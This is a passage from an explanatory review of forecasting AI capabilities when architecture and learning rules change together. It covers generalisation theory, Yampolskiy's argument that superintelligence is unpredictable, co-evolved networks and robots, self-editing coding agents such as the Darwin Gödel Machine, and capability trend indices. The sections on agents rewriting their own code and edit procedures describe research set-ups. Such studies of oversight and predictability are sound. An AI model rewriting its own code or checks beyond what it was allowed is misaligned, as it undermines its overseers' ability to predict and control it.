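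Under the theorem, structure and learning rule can influence each other to any degree without losing the distribution-free guarantee, provided that the joint family stays limited in capacity and the learner still finds the best fit. A learner with infinite capacity has no such guarantee even if its design is fixed, and changing its update rule cannot restore one. Coupled change matters because it may enlarge the family without a designer choosing this. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens when every expansion can be made without worsening the fit and the agent's own measure of success rewards extra capacity. They add that an agent without such a reward can also lose the guarantee if nothing limits its edits.

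The theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, but in many coupled systems an agent's actions change the data it receives next. Other mathematical tools can handle data from a changing source, but the theorem does not automatically extend to that case.

A learner's behaviour can still be predictable without the guarantee, which covers the worst possible source of data. Real data are usually much easier to learn from, and Wang and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory would predict. The scaling laws and precursor alarms described earlier relied on tests against new runs, not on such guarantees.

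Even if a system keeps it, the guarantee does not determine when an ability will appear. The theorem concerns how certain we can be that performance on past examples will carry over to new ones. A learner may be certain to come close to the best function in its family while nobody knows whether that function is good enough to solve a particular task.

### Predicting an agent smarter than the forecaster

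A different limit might apply if self-modifying agents become more intelligent than their designers, as some people expect. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict such a system's actions, even if they know its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and his proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

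Yampolskiy's argument is weak where it infers that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. A person with a copy of the system's program could run it on the same inputs and read off the answers, provided any random choices were copied too. This might take a lot of time and computing power, but the person would not need to understand the decisions or be able to reach them unaided. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is doing the predicting, but then his argument limits only what people can predict without a computer.

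Yampolskiy's argument also concerns perfect prediction of every decision. A beginner at chess can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, but not what the grandmaster will do in a quiet position. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and his argument does not establish how accurate they can be.

A common reply is that we can predict outcomes without predicting each action. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they could expect it to play to win. Yampolskiy himself uses this example and quotes several writers who develop the point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that we could tell from a powerful system's values what kind of world it would create. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argues that we can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello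 Herreshoff, who studied self-modifying agents, propose inspecting an agent's design to predict the consequences of running it.

These replies work best when the goal is clear and the agent is known to be competent. Winning at chess is a precise goal, and a game ends before it can have many side effects. With a vaguer goal, such as making the world better, a forecaster may have little idea which outcome the agent will pursue. Yampolskiy points out that even a known goal can be reached in many ways, most of which could be harmful. Someone who cares about those harms needs to predict more than whether the agent will succeed.

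Yampolskiy's argument depends on a gap in intelligence, not on changes to structure or learning rules. Deep Blue, for example, did not rewrite itself during a game. But a self-modifying agent that designs a smarter successor is in the same position as the forecaster, because it must approve the successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The agent can still judge the successor by its expected results, though the limits on automated gates then apply.

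Forecasts of emergent capabilities are usually about outcomes, such as whether a system will be able to win at chess or solve a class of problems, rather than which moves or steps it will choose. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore weak evidence that such forecasts must fail. But the reply about outcomes does not show that they will succeed, because it starts from an agent already known to be capable. Deep Blue's developers could expect strong play because they had built and tested a strong player, but it is harder to predict when a system will first become one.

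## How strongly structure and learning rule interact in experiments

The proofs do not measure how much structure and learning rule affect each other in practice. Suppose a developer has tested three of the four combinations of two structures and two learning rules, with these invented scores:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure A | 60 | 50 |
| Structure B | 50 | not tested |

A system with structure A and learning rule 1 might score 60 points. Switching to rule 2 lowers the score by 10 points, and so does replacing structure A with structure B while keeping rule 1. If these effects add up, structure B with rule 2 will score 40. But it could score 90, because rule 2 might suit B's wiring unusually well. The 50-point difference is the interaction between structure and rule. The first three tests don't measure this interaction, so a developer who tries one change at a time would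 reject both changes and miss the best combination.

Forecasts need more tests when structure and learning rule interact. If the effects of 50,000 structures and 75 rules simply add together, a forecaster can predict every combination from 50,074 tests, by testing one structure with every rule and one rule with every other structure. If each pair can interact in its own way, the forecaster has to test all 3,750,000 combinations.

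### One learning rule in 50,000 networks

Medvid and colleagues drew 50,000 random genomes of 54 numbers each, grew a network from each genome, and scored it by how many steps it could balance a pole, up to 500. They first tested the networks with frozen weights. They then let the weights change under the one-line learning rule described earlier and tested every network with 75 combinations of the rule's learning rate η and decay λ, which took 3,750,000 tests. A positive η strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and a negative η weakens them.

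Their measure of interaction is fixed-setting regret, the share of the best possible gain that is lost when every network gets the same settings:

regret = 1 − (average gain with the best shared setting) / (average gain with each network's own best setting)

If structure and rule did not interact, one setting would be best for every network, and regret would be zero.

| Score with frozen weights | Networks | Average gain with own best setting | Regret |
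|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 47,638 | 2.2 | 59% |
| 200 to 350 | 1,235 | 35.7 | 52% |
| 350 to 450 | 256 | 60.6 | 86% |
| 450 to 475 | 102 | 22.5 | 89% |
| 475 or more | 769 | 7.7 | 100% |

Most of the networks were poor controllers, and learning barely helped them. Among networks that scored between 350 and 450, choosing the best learning setting for each network added 60.6 points on average, while the best single setting for all of them added about 8.5. Some of this gap is noise, because the best of 75 scores partly reflects luck. When the researchers chose settings using half of the trials and tested them on the other half, 74% to 92% of the advantage remained.

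The population still showed clear tendencies. In a wider search, among networks that scored between 200 and 475, negative learning rates outperformed positive ones by more than half a standard deviation. Positive rates without decay lowered these networks' scores by 85 to 120 points on average.

But a population's average can be a poor guide to a single network. Medvid and colleagues also tested 513 networks on Acrobot, where the controller must swing up a two-link pendulum. More than 90% improved when each used its own best setting, but no shared setting improved the average, so regret was 100%. Negative rates did better on average, although more networks did best with a positive rate (185) than with a negative one (151).

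Even when regret is high, a network's best setting might still be predictable from its design. Medvid and colleagues checked one possible clue, the size of the initial weights, and found no relation to whether a network performed best with a negative rate. Networks that performed best with positive rates had weight changes 2.6 times as large, but a forecaster can see this only once learning is under way. Regret also reflects both wiring and initial weights, because each genome determines both.

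### Grown and random networks

Medvid and colleagues tested whether strong interaction is specific to grown networks. They generated 11,810 random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as successful grown ones. Among networks scoring between 350 and 450, regret was 40% for random networks and 86% for grown ones. Among those scoring between 450 and 475, it was 14% for random networks and 89% for grown ones. They concluded that growth produces networks whose best settings differ more than those of random networks.

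The comparison is weak, because the figures for random networks come from groups of only 18 and four. Small groups tend to have low regret, since the shared setting is chosen to suit those same few networks, and a group of one would have none. A fairer test would repeatedly draw groups of 18 and four from the grown networks and calculate regret for each. The random networks also had a different distribution of weights from the grown ones. The evidence that grown networks need individual settings is much stronger than the evidence that they need them more than random networks do.

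### Evolving the rule with the network

In a further experiment, Medvid and colleagues let the rule's settings evolve along with the genomes. For each task, they compared 30 such runs with 30 in which the weights stayed frozen and 30 in which every network learned with the same fixed settings. Each run had 50 networks and lasted 200 generations.

The evolved settings followed the tendencies in the survey. On pole balancing, 21 of the 30 runs ended with a negative learning rate. If both signs were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. On Acrobot, where the survey had found no consistent sign and much smaller useful rates, evolution produced rates close to zero, 18 of them negative. Someone who had seen the survey could therefore have forecast the usual result for each task, but would have been wrong about the sign in nine of the pole-balancing runs.

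The learning rule seems to have influenced the structure too. On pole balancing, networks that evolved their own settings had a median of 277 connections, compared with 357 for networks with fixed settings. The median with frozen weights was 328, which is close enough to 277 that the difference could be due to chance.

Evolving the rule never improved performance. Pole balancing could not have shown an improvement, because all three groups reached the maximum score within two generations. On Acrobot, all three stopped improving at about the same level. The researchers then doubled the mass of the pendulum's lower link partway through each trial. Runs with evolving rules took a median of ten generations to reach a set score, compared with three for runs with frozen weights. They also ended slightly lower, though that difference could be chance. Evolution could find structures that handled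 the heavier link without any learning, and two extra settings slowed the search.

The result might differ on harder tasks, because learning during a task did help on the harder ones that Lin and Chen used. Their learning rules did not evolve, however. The rule that Medvid and colleagues used has only two adjustable numbers, shared by every connection. A rule with separate settings for each connection could interact with structure in many more ways.

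### A threshold between learning and not learning

Medvid and colleagues suggest that their runs with the heavier link may have favoured fixed behaviour because learning was not worth its cost. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated when this happens in a simple choice task. An agent makes T choices in its lifetime. One option always pays nothing. The other has an average payoff μ, drawn anew for each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ, and single payoffs vary around μ. If the agent spends its first n choices exploring the uncertain option, its expected total is

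−n + E[(T − n)·μ, counted only if the agent's estimate of μ is positive]

Suppose the uncertain option's payoff stays the same within a lifetime, so one try reveals μ exactly. That try loses one point on average. If σ is 1, knowing μ gains an average of 0.083 points per later choice, or 8.2 points over the remaining 99 choices of a 100-choice lifetime. If σ is 0.5, the total gain is only about 0.4 points, so the best agent never tries the uncertain option, even though it would have been better in about 2% of lifetimes.

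Lange and Sprekeler trained networks on many lifetimes, so that a network could acquire a way of learning within each lifetime. The calculation roughly predicted when the networks would learn and when they would stick to a fixed choice, and the boundary between the two moved with the length of the lifetime as expected. Near the boundary, the researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Some never explored, while others explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

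So a forecaster can calculate where learning stops being worthwhile, but can only give probabilities for a single network near that point. The experiment shows that a small change in conditions can determine whether a system acquires a learning rule, but it does not measure how structure and rule interact, because the networks all had the same design.

### Learning rules that spread through a population

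A structure and a learning rule can interact so strongly that neither has any effect without the other, so testing them separately would miss their combined effect. In *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) studied a game in which two agents each earn 1 if both cooperate. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns b, which is more than 1, and agents otherwise earn nothing. After each round, agents may copy someone who did better. If everyone plays everyone, cooperation dies out. It also dies out when agents play only their four neighbours on a square grid, if each compares itself with one random neighbour and only sometimes copies a neighbour who did better. But if agents on the grid always copy their most successful neighbour, cooperation can survive for values of b up to 1.5.

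Moyano and Sánchez then had agents copy a neighbour's rule whenever they copied its move. In one simulation with b = 1.2, 12% of the 10,000 agents began with the rule of copying their best neighbour. The rest copied a neighbour picked at random, with better odds for higher payoffs, and sometimes copied one that had done worse than they had. Cooperation disappeared after about 300 rounds when the rules stayed fixed, but when they could spread, the best-neighbour rule took over completely and about three-quarters of the agents ended up cooperating. A forecast based on the fixed-rule result would have wrongly predicted that cooperation would disappear.

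Knowing the final structure and rule is not always enough to predict the outcome. For values of b between about 1.25 and 1.33, the best-neighbour rule again took over the mixed population, but this population ended with more cooperation than one in which everybody had used that rule from the start. Both had the same grid and the same final rule, so the difference must come from the moves and positions that the early rounds produced.

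Moyano and Sánchez also found that rules usually spread at the expense of others if they led agents to switch less often. This pattern could help a forecaster. To test it, they slowed agents whose rule normally lost, letting them update only once every 100 rounds, and these agents then won. But when slow and normal agents both copied their best neighbour, the normal ones survived at every value of b. The grid never changed in these simulations, so the results concern rules that evolve together with behaviour on a fixed structure.

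### New bodies with old controllers

Experiments with simulated robots change the structure, here the robot's body, more drastically. Evolution or training adjusts the numbers in the robot's controller, but the procedure for adjusting them stays fixed, so these experiments mostly show how structure interacts with learned parameters. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) note in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* that optimizing a robot's body and controller together is similar to evolving a neural network's wiring along with its weights.

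They give the example of a walking robot that acquires longer legs. Its controller still applies the force that suited the shorter legs, so the robot can't swing the new legs far enough and walks badly. With a suitable controller, it might walk faster than its parent. But an ordinary evolutionary algorithm discards the robot at once because its first score is low.

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes and gave new bodies time to adapt. One robot could eliminate another only if it performed better and had gone through fewer generations since its last change of body. Over 30 runs, this protection raised the average distance travelled from 21.7 to 32.0 cube lengths. New bodies that started out worse than their parents later overtook them 76.7 times per run, compared with 1.4 times without protection. Protecting new controllers instead of new bodies produced no significant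 gain, which suggests that changes of body, rather than of controller, made early scores misleading.

Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, measured how misleading early rankings can be. They trained controllers for all 1,305,840 workable bodies that fit on a three-by-three grid to estimate each body's potential. Among the best 1% of bodies, the ranking early in training had almost no correlation with the final ranking.

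They then ran three algorithms that evolve body and controller together, 100 times each. The algorithms found a body in the top 30% of the range of scores in only 17, 22 and 13 runs. Many runs got stuck even though changing a single cell would have raised the body's potential. One of the three algorithms was a version of Cheney and colleagues' protection method, so protection does not always solve the problem. A search that used each body's estimated potential instead of its current score found good bodies consistently, but those estimates had required fully training controllers for all 1.3 million bodies.

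The same difficulty affects methods that improve a body's design through many small calculated steps. According to *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), these methods may change the design in the wrong direction if they ignore how the controller will adapt to each step.

Changing body and controller together can also produce better results than training a controller for the final body alone. Mertan and Cheney took the five best bodies and trained new controllers for them from scratch, ten times each. For two of the bodies, they estimated that a new controller had less than a 1% chance of matching the one that had evolved through a series of different bodies. They call this preliminary because they picked these cases from 300 evolutionary runs. If the result holds up, even full training on the final body can underestimate what a system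 can do when its body and controller change together.

### Bodies that change the speed of learning

Changing a system's structure can also change how quickly it learns, which matters for predicting when an ability will appear. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved robots with jointed limbs. Each robot started with a random controller instead of inheriting one, and trained for five million steps. Evolution selected bodies only by their performance at the end of training, yet the time the best robots needed to reach a fixed standard halved within ten generations. A forecast based on the first generation's learning speed would have predicted about twice the training time that the best later robots needed.

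Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, argue that this trend arose because training stopped too early. They describe the score of a body after C rounds of training as

score = A·tanh(α·C/C*)

where A is the highest score the body can reach, α is its learning speed, and C* is a number of rounds long enough for nearly all bodies to finish learning, here 3,000. Suppose a fast learner has A = 6 and α = 5, and a slow learner has A = 10 and α = 1.5. After 1,000 rounds, a common length in earlier work, the fast learner leads by 5.6 to 4.6. After 3,000 rounds, the slow learner leads by 9.1 to 6.0. Short training therefore selects for speed, even if the goal is a high final score.

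In simulated soft robots, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between learning speed and highest score among 250 good bodies. When robots trained for only 200 rounds, the survivors' learning speed rose over the generations, but with 3,000 rounds it stayed roughly constant. This difference supports their explanation, and they point out that Gupta and colleagues' robots were still improving when training ended. But they did not rerun the experiment with jointed robots, so the original trend could still have other causes.

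Longer training corrects most of the error, and its length can vary between generations. Song and colleagues extended training only when the robots selected to survive learned at least 10% faster than the population average. On three tasks, this method found bodies about as good as those from full training, with 65% to 81% fewer training rounds.

Some systems need no such correction, because their best learning settings barely depend on structure. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) varied the width and depth of networks that switch between tasks, with sizes from 3,641 to 59,041 parameters. The best product of learning rate and training time stayed the same. A forecaster could find that value on the smallest network and use it for the largest, which is impossible for the grown networks with 100% regret. Making a regular design wider or deeper may change a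 network less than growing a new wiring pattern from a different genome.

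## Whether forecasts survive changes to a system's own design

Self-modifying agents rewrite their own code dozens of times in one experiment, and AI companies change their models' architecture and training methods from one generation to the next. Both leave records that researchers can compare with forecasts. These comparisons concern how certain forecasts are and how far ahead they extend, not whether prediction is possible in principle.

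### The loop inside a self-modifying agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that improves itself by trial and error, as He explains in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). It keeps an archive of working versions and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's log from a failed task and proposes a general improvement.
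3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. If it still works, it can become a parent too.

The probability of picking a parent is proportional to

σ(10·(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks it solves, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is again an S-shaped function. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has no children is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 50% and has four. The search therefore returns to weaker versions that it has not yet explored.

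Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents follow a similar loop but can also rewrite the part that proposes edits. Performance can change greatly even when the language model's weights are fixed. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised one open model's score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 50.8% to 93.3% by evolving only the code around the model.

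### Forecasting one edit ahead

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a forecaster to the hyperagent loop. The forecaster is a program that gives a language model the current agent, past results and the proposed edit. For each coding task, it estimates the probability of four outcomes: the edited agent produces a solution that passes the tests, produces one that fails, finishes without a solution, or does not finish. If the predicted score is lower than the current agent's actual score, the agent gets one chance to revise the edit. The edited agent then takes the test whatever the forecast, so the researchers can check every forecast.

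Every five generations, the agent also rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions using its past errors. The old and new versions then forecast the same five later edits, and the new one replaces the old only if its forecasts are better.

In five runs of 40 generations on Polyglot, the new version had a lower error in 19 of 28 comparisons. If rewriting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this good would occur about 4% of the time. Comparisons within a run may not be independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Across four kinds of task, the final forecasters had 9% to 24% less error than the original ones on edits from the first five generations, but the later versions could have learned from those edits.

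A forecaster can improve a lot and still make poor forecasts. Xie and colleagues measured error on the coding tasks by the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and giving all four outcomes equal odds scores 0.75. They describe the absolute figures for only one update, in which the score improved from 0.617 to 0.595. Both versions did better than equal odds, but neither was close to perfect.

A harder test is whether the forecaster beats someone who ignores the edit and always gives the usual frequencies. This simple rule has an expected Brier score of

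1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

where the p's are the frequencies of the four outcomes. Suppose that 30% of attempts pass, 50% fail the tests, and the other two outcomes occur 10% of the time each. The rule scores 0.64, slightly worse than the forecaster. But if 30% pass and the other 70% all fail the tests, the rule scores 0.42, much better than the forecaster. Xie and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their results do not establish how good the forecasts are.

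The researchers tested whether the forecaster uses the edit itself by hiding the proposed change for 15 edits to agents that reviewed papers and designed rewards for robots. The forecaster could still see the parent agent's code, its results and the history. Seeing the change reduced forecast error by 16% on paper review and 20% on robotics. Some of the information in the edits comes from plain mistakes. In one case, an edit had broken the program's syntax, and the forecaster gave an 88% probability that the agent would not finish any given task. The agent then repaired the edit.

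### Whether better forecasts produced better agents

The original agent solved 16.27% of 166 coding tasks kept out of the evolution. The median gain was 22 tasks (13.25 percentage points) with the forecaster and nine tasks (5.42 points) with ordinary hyperagents.

Part of this difference arose because runs with the forecaster used more tokens, about 170 million on average, compared with 49 million for ordinary runs. Xie and colleagues also compared the best score found so far, averaged over the whole run. The forecaster's advantage on this measure was 46% when both methods had 40 generations, but 10.9% when both had the same number of tokens.

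Part of the gain may also have come from reconsidering each edit. In a control condition, the agent reconsidered every edit without seeing a forecast. Its descendants solved an average of 29.25% of the ten preliminary tasks, compared with 29.5% with selective use of the forecaster and 17% for ordinary hyperagents. Selective forecasting found strong agents somewhat earlier than this control, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

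Some of what the forecaster learned carried over to a new task. Xie and colleagues took a forecaster that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used it while new agents learned to grade mathematics. These agents were 4 points more accurate on held-out problems than agents developed with a fresh forecaster. The transferred forecaster's instructions were to begin with the parent's past results and then adjust for the code change. This kind of rule can remain useful after both the agent and its task have changed, though the experiment transferred only one forecaster.

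All these forecasts cover only the next edit. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the method to sequences of edits whose early steps bring little gain but make larger gains possible later. Nobody has yet shown that forecasts of such sequences work.

### When a failure does not reveal what the edit will fix

When the Darwin Gödel Machine edited an agent in response to a particular failed task, the new agent solved that task no more often than the parent's other failed tasks. The system chooses the task at random, so He could compare it fairly with the others. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times, and about 16.4 successes would be expected if the choice had made no difference.

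The test would probably have detected a large effect, but a small one remains possible. It had a 96% chance of detecting a 10-point increase in a task's chance of repair from being chosen, and a 72% chance of detecting a 6-point increase. Goals written by people also had little clear effect. Of 25 attempts with the goal of stopping agents from submitting empty solutions, eight produced a working agent that submitted them less often, compared with 22 of 101 other attempts.

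These results fit with those of Xie and colleagues, because knowing which failure prompted an edit is different from knowing what the edit changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits are meant to be general improvements, and three different failures once led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A forecaster could not predict what such an edit would fix from the failed task alone, but might be able to after reading the edit.

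A forecast that an edit will fix its target can be correct even if the edit makes the system worse overall. In one experiment, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the right answer. It then answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other questions it had failed. But its average score over all questions fell by 19 points, because the revisions fixed about 10 of 37 failures and broke about 44 of 143 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers had the wrong format, ran out of space or contained no final answer.

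In a second study by He, the rules for the final answer were outside the text that the model could edit. Revising sound instructions then lowered accuracy on new questions by only 0.2 to 1.0 points on average. Other details differed between the studies, so the fixed rules may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that a designer can make self-modification more predictable by keeping a few critical parts fixed.

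### From one edit to many descendants

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software problems, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. The average gain per edit was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so a forecast of "little change" would be right on average but often wrong about a particular edit.

The parent's score still helps predict the child's. When two parents differed by 10 points, their children differed by about 6.5 points on average. If the difference shrank by the same proportion in every generation, it would be 4.2 points for grandchildren and 1.2 points after five generations. The true decline is probably slower, since some of the first drop comes from luck in the parents' scores and would not happen again in later generations.

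The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later design, judges potential parents partly by how their descendants perform. According to Liu and colleagues, it draws a random estimate of each agent's promise from

Beta(κ·(1 + successes), κ·(1 + failures))

and edits the agent with the highest estimate. Beta is a probability distribution between 0 and 1, κ controls how widely the estimates vary, and the successes and failures include those of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved six of ten tasks but its children solved only four of 20, while agent B solved five of ten and its children solved 12 of 20. A has the better score of its own. But its average estimate is 11/32, or 34%, compared with 18/32, or 56%, for B, so the program will usually edit B.

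This method assumes that descendants' results provide useful information beyond an agent's current score, but using it does not measure how much they add. The method also cannot help with a new agent without descendants, so any early forecast of what that agent will lead to must rely on its own score, its code or its ancestors' record.

He's data also include an unusually direct comparison for studying coupled change. In the main run, each agent made its own edits, so the procedure for carrying out edits could change with the rest of the code. In another run, the original agent edited every descendant, so that procedure stayed fixed. A separate model wrote the proposals in both runs.

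When agents edited themselves, the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43% in the first half of the SWE-bench run to 55% in the second. When a fixed editor made the changes, the share fell from 42% to 23%. A forecast that the first-half rate would continue would have been off by 12 points for the self-editing agents and 19 for the fixed editor. The fixed editor also failed more often when it edited higher-scoring agents, perhaps because it was less suited to agents that had become unlike it. One run of each kind is too little to establish a general rule, but in these runs the share of working agents was no harder to forecast when the editor changed along with the agents.

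He also simulated the runs, assuming that edits help and harm equally on average. The highest score can still rise, because the program keeps many variants and edits the better ones more often. If the edits' true effects have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of ten edits to the same parent raises its score by about 10 points on average. The table compares the highest scores in the real SWE-bench runs with the simulated ones.

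| Type of run | Average change per edit | Highest real score | Median highest simulated score | Range of 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing with an archive | +1.1 points | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor with an archive | −0.7 points | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Self-editing without an archive | +0.1 points | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The overall rise may be easier to forecast than the edits that cause it. However, He took the spread of effects and the survival rates from the same runs, so the simulations show only that selection is enough to explain the rise. A real forecast would have to estimate these values before the run or from its early stages. Even with the right values, the range for the main run covers 28 points.

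Better agents also showed no sign of making better edits. The average gain in the main run fell by 2.1 points every ten generations, so a forecast that extended the early gains would have been too high.

### Steady repairs and sudden success

Liu and colleagues give their agents more evidence for each edit than a single failure. An agent may compare two of its own attempts, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another branch. To explain why this should help, they use a simplified model in which an agent has L components, d of them defective, and each task needs k components to work. The probability of solving a task is

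((L − d)/L)ᵏ

If an agent has 100 components and each task needs ten of them, the agent solves about 11% of tasks when 20 components are defective. Repairing ten of these raises the share to 35%, and repairing five more raises it to 60%. Exact-match scoring produces the same effect.

In this model, comparing attempts narrows down which components could be at fault, so an edit is more likely to target a real defect. A forecaster who knew the number of defects could predict the rise in scores. But the model assumes that repairing one component never changes whether another works. The strong interactions in the pole-balancing networks suggest that this assumption will often be false.

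The agent's visible instructions may also not fully predict its behaviour. In Tallam (2026), *Layered Mutability*, an agent was given new instructions to be quick and decisive, and it stored memories while following them. About two-thirds of the change in its behaviour remained after the old instructions were restored, because the agent kept those memories. The experiment used only five test tasks and one type of model, but it illustrates why a forecaster needs to know what is in the agent's memory as well as its current instructions.

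### One index for many model designs

People still decide how to build each new generation of large language models, but the models increasingly help with the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. One generation can therefore affect the design of the next, though less directly than when an agent edits itself.

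Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for a trend that persists through such changes. Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time before the best models reach nearly perfect scores, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' results link their tests.

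The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The formula doesn't include dates or computing power, so it did not force the trend to be linear.

Ho and colleagues also asked what someone would have predicted in September 2024, just before the appearance of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model. Extending the earlier trend line would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. The researchers chose the date to make the test especially difficult, so the result is fairly good evidence that an aggregate trend can survive a change in training methods.

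The same formula explains how individual abilities can appear suddenly while the index rises steadily. If a benchmark has α = 5 and the best model is one year of ordinary progress below its difficulty, that model scores 6%. The best model scores 50% a year later and 94% the year after that. To predict this rise, a forecaster needs D and α. Ho and colleagues found that these are hardest to estimate for the newest and most difficult benchmarks, because almost all models still score near zero.

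A single index also leaves out differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The uncertainty grows when the index is converted into the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people. Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4 units, which Ho and colleagues associate with tasks of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

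### A steady trend with changing causes

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing. On this estimate, algorithms account for a little over half of the annual increase of 0.55 units, and greater compute for most of the rest. If algorithmic progress doubled while compute kept growing as before, the rate would rise to about 0.85 units a year. Someone who saw only the past trend could not tell whether to expect the slower rate or the faster one.

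The division is very uncertain. The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but estimates from different families of models range from no improvement to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that a new algorithm helps equally at every scale, which may be wrong.

OpenAI's models show how the main cause of capability gains can change. Earlier versions of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It still scored 2.65 on the capability index, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4.

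OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's measurements of pretraining itself, using log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text kept out of training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the gains in that period came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

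A forecaster who relied on this loss would have missed much of the progress from 2023 to 2025. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss often have similar abilities even when their architectures differ, but they compared models trained only to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. The relation between loss and ability can therefore hold across some changes in structure but fail when developers add a new kind of learning.

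There are reasons for some caution about the measurements. OpenAI used its own internal code as the test text, and Mowshowitz reports concerns that a change in how the models divide text into tokens could have affected the early part of the curve. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

### Detecting when the trend has changed

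Ho and colleagues fitted a trend whose slope could change once, and the best fit put the change in spring 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But the change in slope came several months before the first of those models, so they may not fully explain it.

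Detecting such changes quickly is hard. In simulations, the method took two to three months to detect a real doubling of the pace, and it also reported an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. Forecasters should therefore investigate a reported acceleration before changing long-range forecasts.

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, later examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and thought AI's help with research caused much of the acceleration.

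METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade and perhaps easier to automate. Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to state exactly how much AI was speeding up research, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

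If METR is right about the cause, progress now depends partly on the abilities of the models it produces. A forecast based on the old trend could then underestimate progress, even if companies continue to spend and hire at the same rate. A forecaster would need to predict which research tasks the next models can take over and how much those tasks limit the pace of research.

### Forecasts scored against outcomes

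AI R&D accelerated more than some informed people had expected. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate was about 2, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, although its upper end meets the lower end of METR's interval and the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Mowshowitz also judges that events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress.

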